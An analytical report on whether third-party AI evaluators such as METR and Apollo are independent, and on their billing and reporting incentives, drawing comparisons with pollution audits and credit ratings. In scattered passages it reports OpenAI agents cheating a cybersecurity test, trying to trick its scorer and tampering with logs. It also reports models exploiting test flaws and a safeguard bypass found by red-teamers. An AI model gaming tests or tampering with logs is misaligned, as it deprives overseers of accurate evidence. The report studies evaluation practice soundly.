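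The number of redactions is a poor measure of independence. Anthropic redacted nothing when it had a veto and METR had read one document, but it redacted a great deal from the embedded assessment, where it had no veto and METR had seen much more. The public learned more from the embedded assessment, although readers have to take more of METR's reasoning on trust.

Under its agreement with Apollo, OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be removed, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how any redactions affect those conclusions. It can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

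Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can report this if it finds the gap in the system's logs, but if there are no logs, it needs OpenAI's confirmation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also makes problems that left no written trace the hardest to publish.

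In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, says auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. He also objects to Amodei's proposal to keep a right of redaction, saying a company that starts by reserving that right has "already lost the game in terms of safety".

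This goes too far, because some details of how to misuse a model would be dangerous to publish no matter who wrote the report. But it is hard to decide what counts as sensitive. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redactions would be a political and commercial question rather than a technical one. The stated reason in METR's November assessment was at least partly commercial, although information that speeds up rival developers could also make AI development more dangerous.

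Chiodo and Edwards also worried that evaluators who share an office with a company's staff, and go for drinks with them on Fridays, may find it hard to criticise them. Edwards called the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". The worry applies even to evaluators who take no money. Short pilots, such as Transluce's six-week one, give evaluators less time to form such friendships, but also less time to understand a complicated company.

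To guard against friendly evaluators, Cotra proposes publishing as much of their evidence as possible. Other scientists could then see which evaluators were competent and tough, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring lenient ones. The November redactions show the limits of this proposal, because readers of METR's assessment can't check whether they would have drawn the same conclusion from the missing evidence, though they know roughly what kind of evidence it is.

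## Could AI evaluators inflate the work they bill for?

An AI evaluator that charges by the hour or passes on its computing costs could pad its bills, much as a wartime contractor could. This risk is inferred from incentives, and none of the accounts of AI evaluation discussed here documents an evaluator overbilling. That is weak reassurance, because no evaluator's prices appear to be public.

An AI company that pays its own evaluator has good reason to check the invoice. A government agency or donor paying for the same work would be closer to the Army's position in Iraq. But an AI company may welcome inflated hours, because long testing looks like evidence of safety.

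### What could an evaluator pad?

Staff hours are the most obvious thing to inflate. An evaluator could bill a full day for someone who spent half of it on another client, or charge a specialist's rate for a junior. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, notes that companies sometimes use outside assessors to add capacity during intensive testing. That is close to hiring temporary staff, which would naturally be billed by the hour.

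The work of expert red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, is harder to check. A virologist who tries for three days to get dangerous advice out of a model and fails may leave much the same record as one who barely tried.

Repeated test runs are even harder to judge, because some repetition is necessary. A model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in about 20 percent of attempts. With 100 attempts, the standard error (roughly, how far chance typically shifts the result) is 4 percentage points. It falls to 2 points with 400 attempts and 1 point with 1,600.

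Going from 400 attempts to 1,600 quadruples the bill and gains one point of precision. That might be worth it if the company's danger threshold is 22 percent, but it would be a waste if the threshold were 50 percent. An evaluator that billed for all 1,600 attempts would not have lied, so the dispute would be about whether the cost was reasonable, as disputes over Iraq contracts usually were.

### What does the computing cost?

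Computing may be the largest item. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe six days they spent at OpenAI investigating its agents' attack on Hugging Face. They estimate that they used about $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models, because they had AI agents read most of the records. If all three worked all six days, that is about $22,000 of computing per person per day, far more than their time would normally cost.

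In a post on October 14, 2026, METR estimated that a two-month investigation would cost more than $10 million. Sixty days at the earlier daily rate would cost $4 million, so the estimate implies heavier computing use, other large costs, or both. On jobs like these, an evaluator that ran its AI agents twice as long as necessary could waste more money than one that billed for a week of staff time nobody worked.

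OpenAI provided free credits for the six days, and the investigators took no payment. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI therefore supplied the tool, funded the work and was its subject, and that nobody has settled who should pay for computing in future.

The $400,000 is also a list price, and OpenAI's own cost was probably lower. If an AI company spends 40 cents to provide each dollar's worth of credits, an evaluator that uses $100,000 more in credits than it needs costs the company $40,000.

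| Who pays for the extra credits | Payer's loss | Effect on the AI company |
|---|---|---|
| The AI company, by giving them away | $40,000 | Loses $40,000 |
| The AI company, by repaying an evaluator that bought them | $40,000, because the $100,000 returns as revenue | Loses $40,000 |
| A government agency or donor | $100,000 | Gains $60,000 |

When an agency or donor pays, the AI company being evaluated profits from the waste and also holds the usage records that could expose that waste. The 40 cents is only an illustration. If the company were short of chips and could have sold the same computing to a customer, the wasted credits would cost it nearly the full $100,000.

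### Who would notice a padded bill?

An AI company that pays its own evaluator is better placed than the Army was to prevent inflated bills. The company loses its own money if it overpays, and embedded evaluators work in its offices and use computing that it can meter. It can also threaten to hire someone else next time, although the Frontier Model Forum says that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely. The company could therefore end up depending on one evaluator, as the Army depended on KBR.

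Usage meters only help if someone checks them. METR (2026) disclosed in August that thieves had stolen one of its access keys in March and used about $600,000 of free credits over three weeks. The extra traffic did not stand out because METR was used to running very large tests. METR also had no natural spending limit, because it wasn't paying for its usage. It eventually spotted the problem itself and alerted the AI company that had provided the credits.

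Although this was theft rather than overbilling, the thieves used one and a half times as much as the whole Hugging Face investigation, and METR took weeks to notice even though it had a strong incentive to stop them. An evaluator's own managers could miss ordinary waste on the same scale. METR has since added spending alerts where it can.

A government agency would have a harder time checking the bill. Suppose it hires an evaluator to work inside an AI company, agrees to pay the evaluator's costs plus a fee, and receives an invoice for 3,000 hours and $2 million in credits. The AI company may insist on keeping the evidence confidential, as Anthropic did with much of METR's November assessment. The agency would then be paying for work whose results it could only partly see. An agency with its own technical staff, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, would be harder to fool, because it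 tests frontier models itself and knows roughly what the tests require.

Donors usually give a fixed sum, so there may be no invoice to pad. For a donor, inflated effort would mean that an evaluator did less than it promised or took credit for more than it did. METR (2025), for example, divided its research into workstreams on capabilities, risk assessment and monitoring. A donor can read what each one publishes, but would struggle to tell whether a paper took 2,000 hours or 4,000. A nonprofit has no shareholders to profit from overstated work, but it can still waste money.

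Donors who give through pooled funds, some of which support METR, have less reason to check how evaluators spend the money. If ten donors contribute equally and an evaluator wastes $100,000, each loses $10,000. A $30,000 review that recovered all the money would save the fund $70,000, but no single donor would pay $30,000 to recover $10,000. The fund's managers could commission the review on behalf of all the donors, provided the donors accepted the overhead.

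### When the client wants a bigger number

Unlike the Army, which had no use for an inflated count of diners, an AI company may benefit from an inflated count of testing hours. It can tell customers and regulators that its model went through "thousands of hours of testing", and if it pays a fixed price, the extra hours in the report cost it nothing. The inflated count then makes the model look safer than the actual testing justifies.

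Hours of effort are tempting as evidence partly because they seem reliable, while results are hard to interpret. Cotra notes that companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them.

Suppose two firms test a model's safeguards against a list of 40 types of attack, and both charge $200 an hour.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
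| Hours billed | 2,000 | 600 |
| Bill | $400,000 | $120,000 |
| Distinct attack types tried | 8 | 30 |
| Coverage of the list | 20% | 75% |
| Average hours per type tried | 250 | 20 |

Firm A has the more impressive headline but has left four-fifths of the list untested. Suppose it also lied about its hours, billing for 2,000 when it worked only 1,500. A good auditor would strike the extra 500 hours and save the client $100,000, but the testing would still cover only eight types of attack.

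Coverage can be misleading too. Suppose the model has one serious weakness, equally likely to be in any of the 40 types, and 250 hours on the right type will always find it. Firm A has a 20 percent chance of finding it. If 20 hours on the right type would find it 60 percent of the time, Firm B has a 45 percent chance (0.75 × 0.6). But if the weakness is subtle and 20 hours would find it only 10 percent of the time, Firm B's chance drops to 7.5 percent, and Firm A did the more useful work. A firm can also raise its coverage by counting ten variants of one attack as ten types.

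A single good attack can matter more than either total, even though it counts as only one in a tally of attack types. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test of GPT-5.5 in which experts at the UK's AI Security Institute found one method that got past the safeguards across the malicious cybersecurity requests OpenAI had supplied.

OpenAI recommends that evaluators state exactly which claim a test supports, what budget they used (including tokens, attempts, time and cost) and, where relevant, the expected cost of each successful attempt. If an attack works once in 200 tries and each try costs $10, an evaluator could truthfully report 199 failures even though a criminal could expect to succeed for about $2,000.

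Some evaluators already volunteer unflattering details about their own effort. Jurkovic and colleagues described their review of Anthropic's risk report as "relatively lightweight". In the Hugging Face investigation, AI agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. Wijk and colleagues listed this as a limitation rather than presenting it as a sign of thoroughness, because they could not check it all and had already found errors. They also could not rule out that the model doing the analysis had misled them, since agents running on the same model had joined the attack. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, quoted by TNW, said the field was using flawed tools "to supplement completely inadequate human time".

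To measure their coverage, the investigators picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to trace each one to an agent whose records they held. They estimated that they had a bit over 90 percent of the relevant activity on the agents' message board. This estimate is far more informative than the page count, although it measures how much evidence they had and not how well they understood it.

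### The opposite risk: too little testing

A fixed price would remove the reason to pad the bill but reward the evaluator for stopping early. OpenAI cites a set of cybersecurity tests by the AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved the model's performance by up to 59 percent, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. An evaluator that stopped at 10 million tokens would have understated how dangerous the model was.

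Suppose tokens cost $5 per million and the evaluator plans 200 attempts. The smaller token budget would cost $10,000 and the larger one $100,000. Under a fixed price, an evaluator that uses the smaller budget keeps the $90,000 difference and the AI company gets a more reassuring result, so neither has an immediate reason to complain. If computing were reimbursed at cost, the evaluator would lose nothing by using the larger budget.

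Cutting corners doesn't always make a model look safer. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests, and METR cut the estimate to about 6 hours. An evaluator that skipped this review to save money would have overstated what the model could do. An AI company worried about its safety record would probably object to that mistake, but it might never question a test that was too short.

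The Hugging Face investigation shows how hard it can be to set the right amount of work in advance. The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, after OpenAI invited them back twice. They substantially revised their report each time. They had about 285 agent transcripts for the first two visits and about 1,300 by the end. On an invoice, the four extra days would look like a contractor running up the bill. Under a fixed price for two days, the investigators would have had to skip the later visits or do them unpaid.

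## Do assessors paid by the firms they assess report too favourably?

In other industries, they often do. The best evidence comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in India. False reports of compliance were about 80 percent rarer where factories could no longer choose or pay their auditors and researchers checked the auditors' work. In AI, companies have a lot of influence over their evaluators, but some evaluators have published unwelcome findings.

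The Iraq cases are a poor guide to the danger of overly favourable reports. KBR's customer had a reason to object to high costs, but an AI company may welcome a report that overstates safety and puts the public at risk. Pollution auditors, credit raters and vehicle inspectors are more like AI evaluators, because their clients want a favourable result.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

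Under the rules, the regulator recertified auditors every two years and could strike them off for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that would cost about 40,000 rupees to do properly at a typical textile factory. At that price, some auditors probably didn't take all the measurements.

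The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, most of them textile factories. The researchers left 240 plants under the old system as a control group and randomly chose the other 233 for a treatment with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
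- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of control plants. The researchers could then compare what auditors reported under each system with what a second team found.

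Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for particles in chimney gases. They put 73 percent of plants just below it, at between 75 and 100 percent of the limit. The colleges found that 59 percent of plants were over the limit. The results for all pollutants were less extreme:

| Readings within the legal limit | Control plants | Treatment plants |
|---|---|---|
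| According to the auditors | About 85% | About 67% |
| According to the re-checks | About 56% | About 62% |
| Falsely reported as compliant | About 29% | About 5% |

Some auditors still misreported under the treatment. At plants in the treatment group, auditors reported 39 percent of particle readings just below the limit, while the colleges found only 14 percent in that range.

The treatment also reduced pollution. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary) lower at plants in the treatment group than in the control group. Most of the difference was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few control plants with extremely high readings accounted for some of the difference, which shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the top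 1 percent of readings.

The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because most of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power over 70 percent of the time when its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10 percent of the time when the reading was under one and a half times the limit. Honest reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a bad result was likely to bring a heavy penalty. AI companies that sign voluntary agreements face no comparable penalty for a bad evaluation.

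### Why did the auditors report more honestly?

The experiment cannot show how much each part of the treatment contributed. The researchers introduced the first three parts together, and 473 plants were too few to test them separately.

The parts probably also depended on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, an auditor known for leniency would win more work, even with occasional re-checks. If the central pool paid more but nobody checked the readings, an auditor could keep the extra money or share it with the plant. If auditors were assigned at random but paid the old price, they could not afford to take the measurements.

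Only the accuracy bonus started at a different time, in the second year. The pollution that auditors reported at treatment plants then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations compared with the control group. That suggests the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, so something else could have caused the jump.

The experiment rules out the explanation that the treatment attracted more honest firms. Nine audit firms worked in both the treatment and control groups in the first year, and 15 did in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants in the treatment group than at plants in the control group. Changing the terms on which an evaluator works may therefore do more good than choosing one for its integrity.

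AI evaluations would be harder to check this way. A second team can measure the same chimney a week later and compare the result with a legal limit. Two evaluators who disagree about whether a model might deceive its developers have no such limit to use, and the company may have changed the model in the meantime.

### Bonds, exhaust tests and factory inspections

Credit ratings better show how payment alone can affect an assessment. Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. They originally sold their ratings to investors, but Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974.

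*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of nearly 800 corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While investors were still paying S&P, it rated the bonds lower than Moody's did. After S&P began charging issuers instead, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. They rose only where the conflict of interest was greater, on bonds that promised larger fees or came from weaker borrowers.

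Both agencies rated the same bonds, so a general improvement in companies' finances would not explain the change. But the comparison does not show which ratings were more accurate. S&P may have been too harsh before 1974.

Duflo and colleagues cite two other studies of ratings. One found that a rating agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team. The other compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

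Competition can make the problem worse. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. The state restricted what garages could charge for a test, which left little room to compete on price. Garages with more rivals nearby passed more cars, and they were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Drivers of polluting cars have a reason to prefer a lenient garage, since other people breathe most of the fumes.

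Few organisations can evaluate frontier models well, so an AI company cannot easily shop around for a lenient one. More evaluators would help only if they competed on something other than leniency.

Supply-chain audits allow a more direct comparison of payers. Brands often require their suppliers to pass an inspection of factory working conditions, and either the brand or the factory may pay for it. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Short, Toffel and Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid. Auditors also reported fewer when they had inspected the factory before, which supports the worry that embedded AI evaluators will become too friendly with their hosts.

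The garage and factory studies were observational, so factories that pay for their own audits, for example, may differ from other factories in ways the researchers could not measure. But across all of these industries, assessors were more lenient when the party they were judging had more power over their income.

### What holds a lenient assessor back?

An assessor that softens a report is more likely to keep the client, but it risks losing other business if it is found out. Suppose a harsh report would cut an evaluator's chance of keeping a client from 90 to 60 percent, and the client is worth $5 million in future profits. Softening the report is then worth $1.5 million to the evaluator. If the chance of exposure is 5 percent and exposure would cost the evaluator $20 million in other business, its expected loss is only $1 million, so it gains by softening the report. An evaluator with $100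 million of other business to lose would have an expected loss of $5 million, so it would do better to report honestly.

By this reasoning, a large consultancy such as Accenture has more reason to be honest than a small firm that depends on one client, although its other business with Anthropic gives it some reason to report favourably.

Duflo and colleagues report some evidence that in Gujarat, auditors known for accuracy could charge more even under the old system, but the premium was not enough to prevent widespread false reporting. They also suggest that assessors in concentrated markets have better incentives to protect their reputations, but add that recent American history shows concentration is not enough without oversight.

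Training seems to help too. In the supply-chain study, better-trained audit teams reported more violations. A poorly trained inspector can miss a locked fire exit even if they have no wish to please the factory, and an inexperienced AI evaluator can likewise miss a dangerous capability.

Legal liability can make assessors harsher without making them more accurate. In 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act increased American rating agencies' exposure to lawsuits and penalties. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) found that the agencies then gave corporate bonds lower ratings and issued more false warnings, and that their downgrades were less informative. An AI evaluator that feared lawsuits might fill its reports with warnings, leaving readers unable to tell which ones mattered.

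### Who paid for FrontierMath?

The best-known dispute over a client's influence on an AI test concerned FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished math problems that the research institute Epoch AI released in November 2024. OpenAI had paid for the work, but Epoch did not say so. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 percent of the problems, compared with about 2 percent for earlier models. The same day, Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support in a revised version of its paper.

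Most people learned of the arrangement in January 2025, after complaints that some mathematicians had written problems without knowing who was paying. Epoch admitted that it should have been more open and said its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions, but Epoch held back a set. OpenAI's promise not to train its models on the material was only verbal.

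No evidence emerged that OpenAI had broken the promise. In April 2025, Epoch tested the public version of o3 and reported a score of about 10 percent. OpenAI had tested a different version in December, probably with more computing power and on a different selection of problems, so both scores could be correct.

FrontierMath measured ability rather than safety, so OpenAI wanted a high score. The episode does not show that Epoch favoured its funder, and Epoch's lower score suggests it was willing to publish an awkward result. But for two months readers had no reason to ask whether OpenAI had seen the problems, because they did not know it had paid for them.

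### Is METR independent?

METR takes no money from AI companies, but critics argue that it depends on them in other ways. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that it is not. Dario Amodei had just compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges objected that bank supervisors have legal authority, while Anthropic can ask METR to leave.

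METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic. Gyges also counts the free tokens METR receives as a financial tie, because tokens are the main product AI companies sell.

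Gyges also traces METR's donors. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which received money from the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. According to Gyges, Coefficient Giving's main funders are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR seems to have mostly stopped taking money directly from Coefficient Giving, but it recently received $10 million from a programme at the research organisation RAND that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but admits having no proof.

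*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) extends this criticism to much of the field. It maps the links among AI companies, charities and the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations. For example, a METR board member was a founding adviser to Transluce. Many members also employ people who used to work for AI companies or for charities whose donors invest in those companies.

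Bak-Coleman uses a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy to ask whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Many probably would, but an assessment can be accurate even if people have good reason to distrust it.

The donors' influence could also push evaluators to report too unfavourably. Many of these charities fund AI safety work because they fear AI could cause a catastrophe. A donor with shares in Anthropic might prefer a reassuring report on its models, while a donor who wants stricter regulation might prefer an alarming one. The maps of funding show that both pressures are possible, but they do not compare what evaluators wrote with what they should have written.

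METR's own account of its *Frontier Risk Report* is more direct evidence of pressure. Each of the four companies could withdraw silently at any point before it approved METR's use of its non-public information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company started and dropped out. The companies could also redact non-public information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

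METR said its need for good working relationships affected its choices, including how hard it pushed back on redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. It also avoided drawing attention to comparisons between companies.

Leaving out a claim you cannot defend is good practice. Avoiding comparisons is a greater loss to readers, because a customer or regulator would want to know which company was the least careful. METR stood by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to veto the report. But METR made these concessions without being paid, so funding assessors through donations instead of company fees would not remove the pressure on them to stay on good terms with the companies.

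### Bad news that evaluators published

METR has also published findings that its hosts could not have welcomed. The *Frontier Risk Report* documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. In August 2026, Wijk and colleagues reported that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had developed, within four hours, a universal way to cheat on the cybersecurity test they were taking. The agents then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

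OpenAI had already disclosed the break-in, though, and it had more to gain from an outside investigation than a company whose problems were still secret. Publishing damaging details about a known incident is an easier test of an assessor's independence than revealing an incident that nobody outside the company knows about.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are better evidence, because METR disputes the company's conclusions in them. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its argument about the risk of its models automating AI research. Anthropic then planned changes to its report, and METR published a second review that took those changes into account.

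METR published both versions of its review and listed the differences. This improves on the process for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), in which METR saw drafts and both sides revised their documents along the way. Private revision can make a report better but also hides how bad the first draft was. When an evaluator publishes both versions, readers can see whether the company fixed the problem or just persuaded the evaluator to drop it.

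According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic's argument relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and a survey of how staff used its models. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

The clearest disagreement came in November. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same document. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private document that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more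 informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's wording was accurate if the figure was 1.97, but a reader could also have taken it to mean 1.3. METR noticed the difference because it had seen the private version, and Anthropic let METR publish the correction.

Before these findings appeared, Gyges doubted that METR had enough people to check a company with thousands of employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's work at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's time. METR held about fifteen interviews. That was enough to challenge Anthropic on one important question, but would not be enough to supervise the whole company.

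Nobody can count the critical findings that evaluators decided not to publish, so a list of published ones cannot show how independent evaluators are overall. METR's willingness to criticise Anthropic is also weak evidence of what Accenture, which Anthropic will pay, would do in the same position.

### Overstating safety without a false statement

Auditors in Gujarat had to invent readings to make a dirty plant look clean, but an AI evaluator can usually give readers the wrong impression with an accurate report. The statements below are hypothetical examples.

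| Route | What the evaluator truthfully reports | What readers may not realise |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | The model passed every cybersecurity test | Nobody tested whether it could help make a biological weapon |
| Weak elicitation | The model failed a dangerous task 50 times | It had no tools and little time on each attempt |
| Late access | Three days of testing found no serious flaw | The company had already trained the model and set its release date |
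| Selective publication | Two outside evaluators judged the risk to be low | A third judged it to be high, and the company withheld that report |
| Hope of future work | Some safeguards could be improved | The first draft called the same safeguards inadequate |

The company often decides the scope of an assessment. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI defined the incident as lasting from July 7 to July 13, and Wijk and colleagues focused mostly on that week. A narrow period can be sensible when investigators have only six days, but if an evaluator reports no evidence of misbehaviour in one week, readers can't conclude anything about the week before.

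Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can do, for example by giving it better tools or more attempts. It can change the result of an evaluation a lot. In the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests, the model did much better with a larger token budget. But elicitation takes effort, and an evaluator has less reason to make that effort if success will upset the client.

Late access also limits what an evaluator can recommend. Fixing a flaw that began early in training might mean repeating months of work. An evaluator that finds such a flaw three days before release may suggest an extra filter, even if it would have recommended retraining had it found the flaw earlier.

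Selective publication can mislead readers even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose a model has a serious flaw and each of five competent evaluators independently has a 30 percent chance of missing it. If the company hires all five and publishes only favourable reports, it has an 83 percent chance of getting at least one to publish (1 − 0.7⁵). OpenAI's 2025 terms would have allowed this kind of selective publication. METR's newer agreement with Anthropic and Apollo's with OpenAI are stricter.

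The hope of future work can motivate an evaluator to use any of these techniques, and it can also influence which of several reasonable analyses the evaluator chooses. In November, METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny, METR based this on a benchmark index, on which it found scores rising 1.9 times as fast. Other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. An evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic could have reported 1.1 as its main estimate and defended every step of the calculation. METR published the range, so readers can see how much the estimate depended on its choice of analysis.

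### Has anyone measured the bias in AI evaluation?

None of the AI studies and reports described above directly measures whether evaluators report more favourably on companies that pay them. The closest is *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, which examines firms that both sell training data to AI developers and rank the developers' models. It names Scale AI, which has ranked OpenAI's models while OpenAI was a customer. A firm in that position has a financial reason to design tests that suit its clients.

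The study's experiment, however, simulated a more innocent bias. Two AI models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stood in for the expert staff of two rival data firms. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a separate model on each set. GPT-4o and Claude then judged the two trained models' responses to 805 new questions. GPT-4o chose the model trained on Claude's answers 49 percent of the time, while Claude chose it 61 percent of the time.

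No money changed hands in the experiment, so this gap measures a preference for familiar answers. It suggests a firm that helps train a model may rate it too highly even when trying to be fair. A fee could make that bias worse, but the experiment cannot show by how much.

A direct test could copy the bond study. Two equally skilled evaluators would assess the same models with the same access and computing budget, one paid by the developer and the other by someone with no stake in the result. Researchers would need enough models to separate the effect of payment from differences in judgement. Outsiders cannot yet sort existing evaluations into these two groups, because they often don't know whether the developer paid.

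## Which defence tools for checking bills and claims would work on AI evaluators?

Most of the Pentagon's tools for checking bills would work on an AI evaluator's invoices if the buyer wrote them into the contract. They would do little about an evaluator that bills honestly but overstates how safe a model is. The best remedy for that is re-performance, where a second evaluator redoes a random sample of the tests. The False Claims Act carries the heaviest penalties, but it normally doesn't apply to a private evaluator reporting to a private company.

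| Tool | Transfers against inflated effort? | Transfers against overstated safety? |
|---|---|---|
| Certified cost or pricing data | Partly | No |
| Cost accounting standards | Partly | No |
| Unannounced timesheet checks | Fully | No |
| Withholding payment over poor systems | Fully, for paid evaluators | Partly, if the systems include test records |
| Audit rights over subcontractors | Fully | Partly |
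| False Claims Act | Only where federal money is at stake | Only where federal money is at stake |
| Suspension or debarment | Only for federal work | Only for federal work |
| Re-performance of a sample of tests | Partly | Mostly, except for rare dangers and tests nobody ran |

### Certified prices

Before agreeing on a large contract without competition, a contractor normally has to give the government the facts behind its price, such as suppliers' quotes and the hours that similar jobs took. It certifies that these facts are accurate, complete and current. If they were not, the government can cut the price by the amount the error added, with interest.

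This rule now covers fewer contracts. The threshold rose from $2 million to $2.5 million in October 2025, according to Redstone GCI's *2026 NDAA Increases the Truthful Cost or Pricing Data Act (TINA) Threshold*. Congress then raised it to $10 million for contracts signed after June 30, 2026. Older contracts keep the lower threshold, which usually applies to later changes to them as well, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The $10 Million TINA Threshold Is Now in Effect* (2026). Below the threshold, officials must still decide whether a price is fair, and can ask for uncertified data.

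The rule suits cases like KBR's dining proposal, which overstated the price of a subcontract KBR had already awarded, because the true price is a fact the contractor has to disclose. But a certificate covers facts and not judgement, so a contractor that truthfully reports a terrible quote has complied. Officials can also waive the rule, as the Corps did for KBR's Kuwaiti fuel supplier.

An AI company could put a similar clause in its own contracts. Suppose an evaluator quotes 2,000 hours at $200 an hour and says its last similar job took that long. If its timesheets for that job show 1,400 hours, the client could reclaim $120,000.

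The Pentagon might find it harder to use the rule on the same evaluator. According to the National Law Review, the defence act for fiscal year 2026 exempts "nontraditional" contractors from requirements on certified pricing data, government cost accounting and business systems. These are broadly companies that have not recently done defence work under the full cost accounting standards, which probably describes most specialist AI evaluators. The act also exempts them from the FAR's cost principles, including the test of whether a cost is reasonable. An agency hiring such an evaluator on cost-plus terms would have to write its own protections into the contract.

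### Consistent accounts and honest timesheets

The cost accounting standards are nineteen rules that stop a contractor from changing its bookkeeping to suit each customer. Suppose an evaluator charges a government agency directly for the security officer who guards the agency's project, but puts the officers who guard other clients' projects into general overhead. If the agency pays 40 percent of that overhead, it pays for its own officer and 40 percent of the cost of the other clients' officers. The standards forbid this by requiring the contractor to treat costs with the same purpose in the same way.

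Congress has narrowed these rules too. The consultancy HKA reports that the 2026 act raises the threshold for applying the standards to $35 million and the threshold for full coverage from $50 million to $100 million. Between those levels, contractors must follow only four of the nineteen standards, according to Liberaltus Consulting. The act also exempts the fixed-price or commercial portions of some contracts, according to Inside Government Contracts' *FY26 NDAA Aims to Raise the Dollar Thresholds* (2025).

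Few AI evaluations are likely to reach $35 million. The standards would also be a heavy burden for a small nonprofit. The large disputes in Iraq were mostly about prices, which consistent bookkeeping does not fix. The main risk is that an evaluator will bill hours worked for a fixed-price client to a client that pays its costs, and a simpler clause would cover that.

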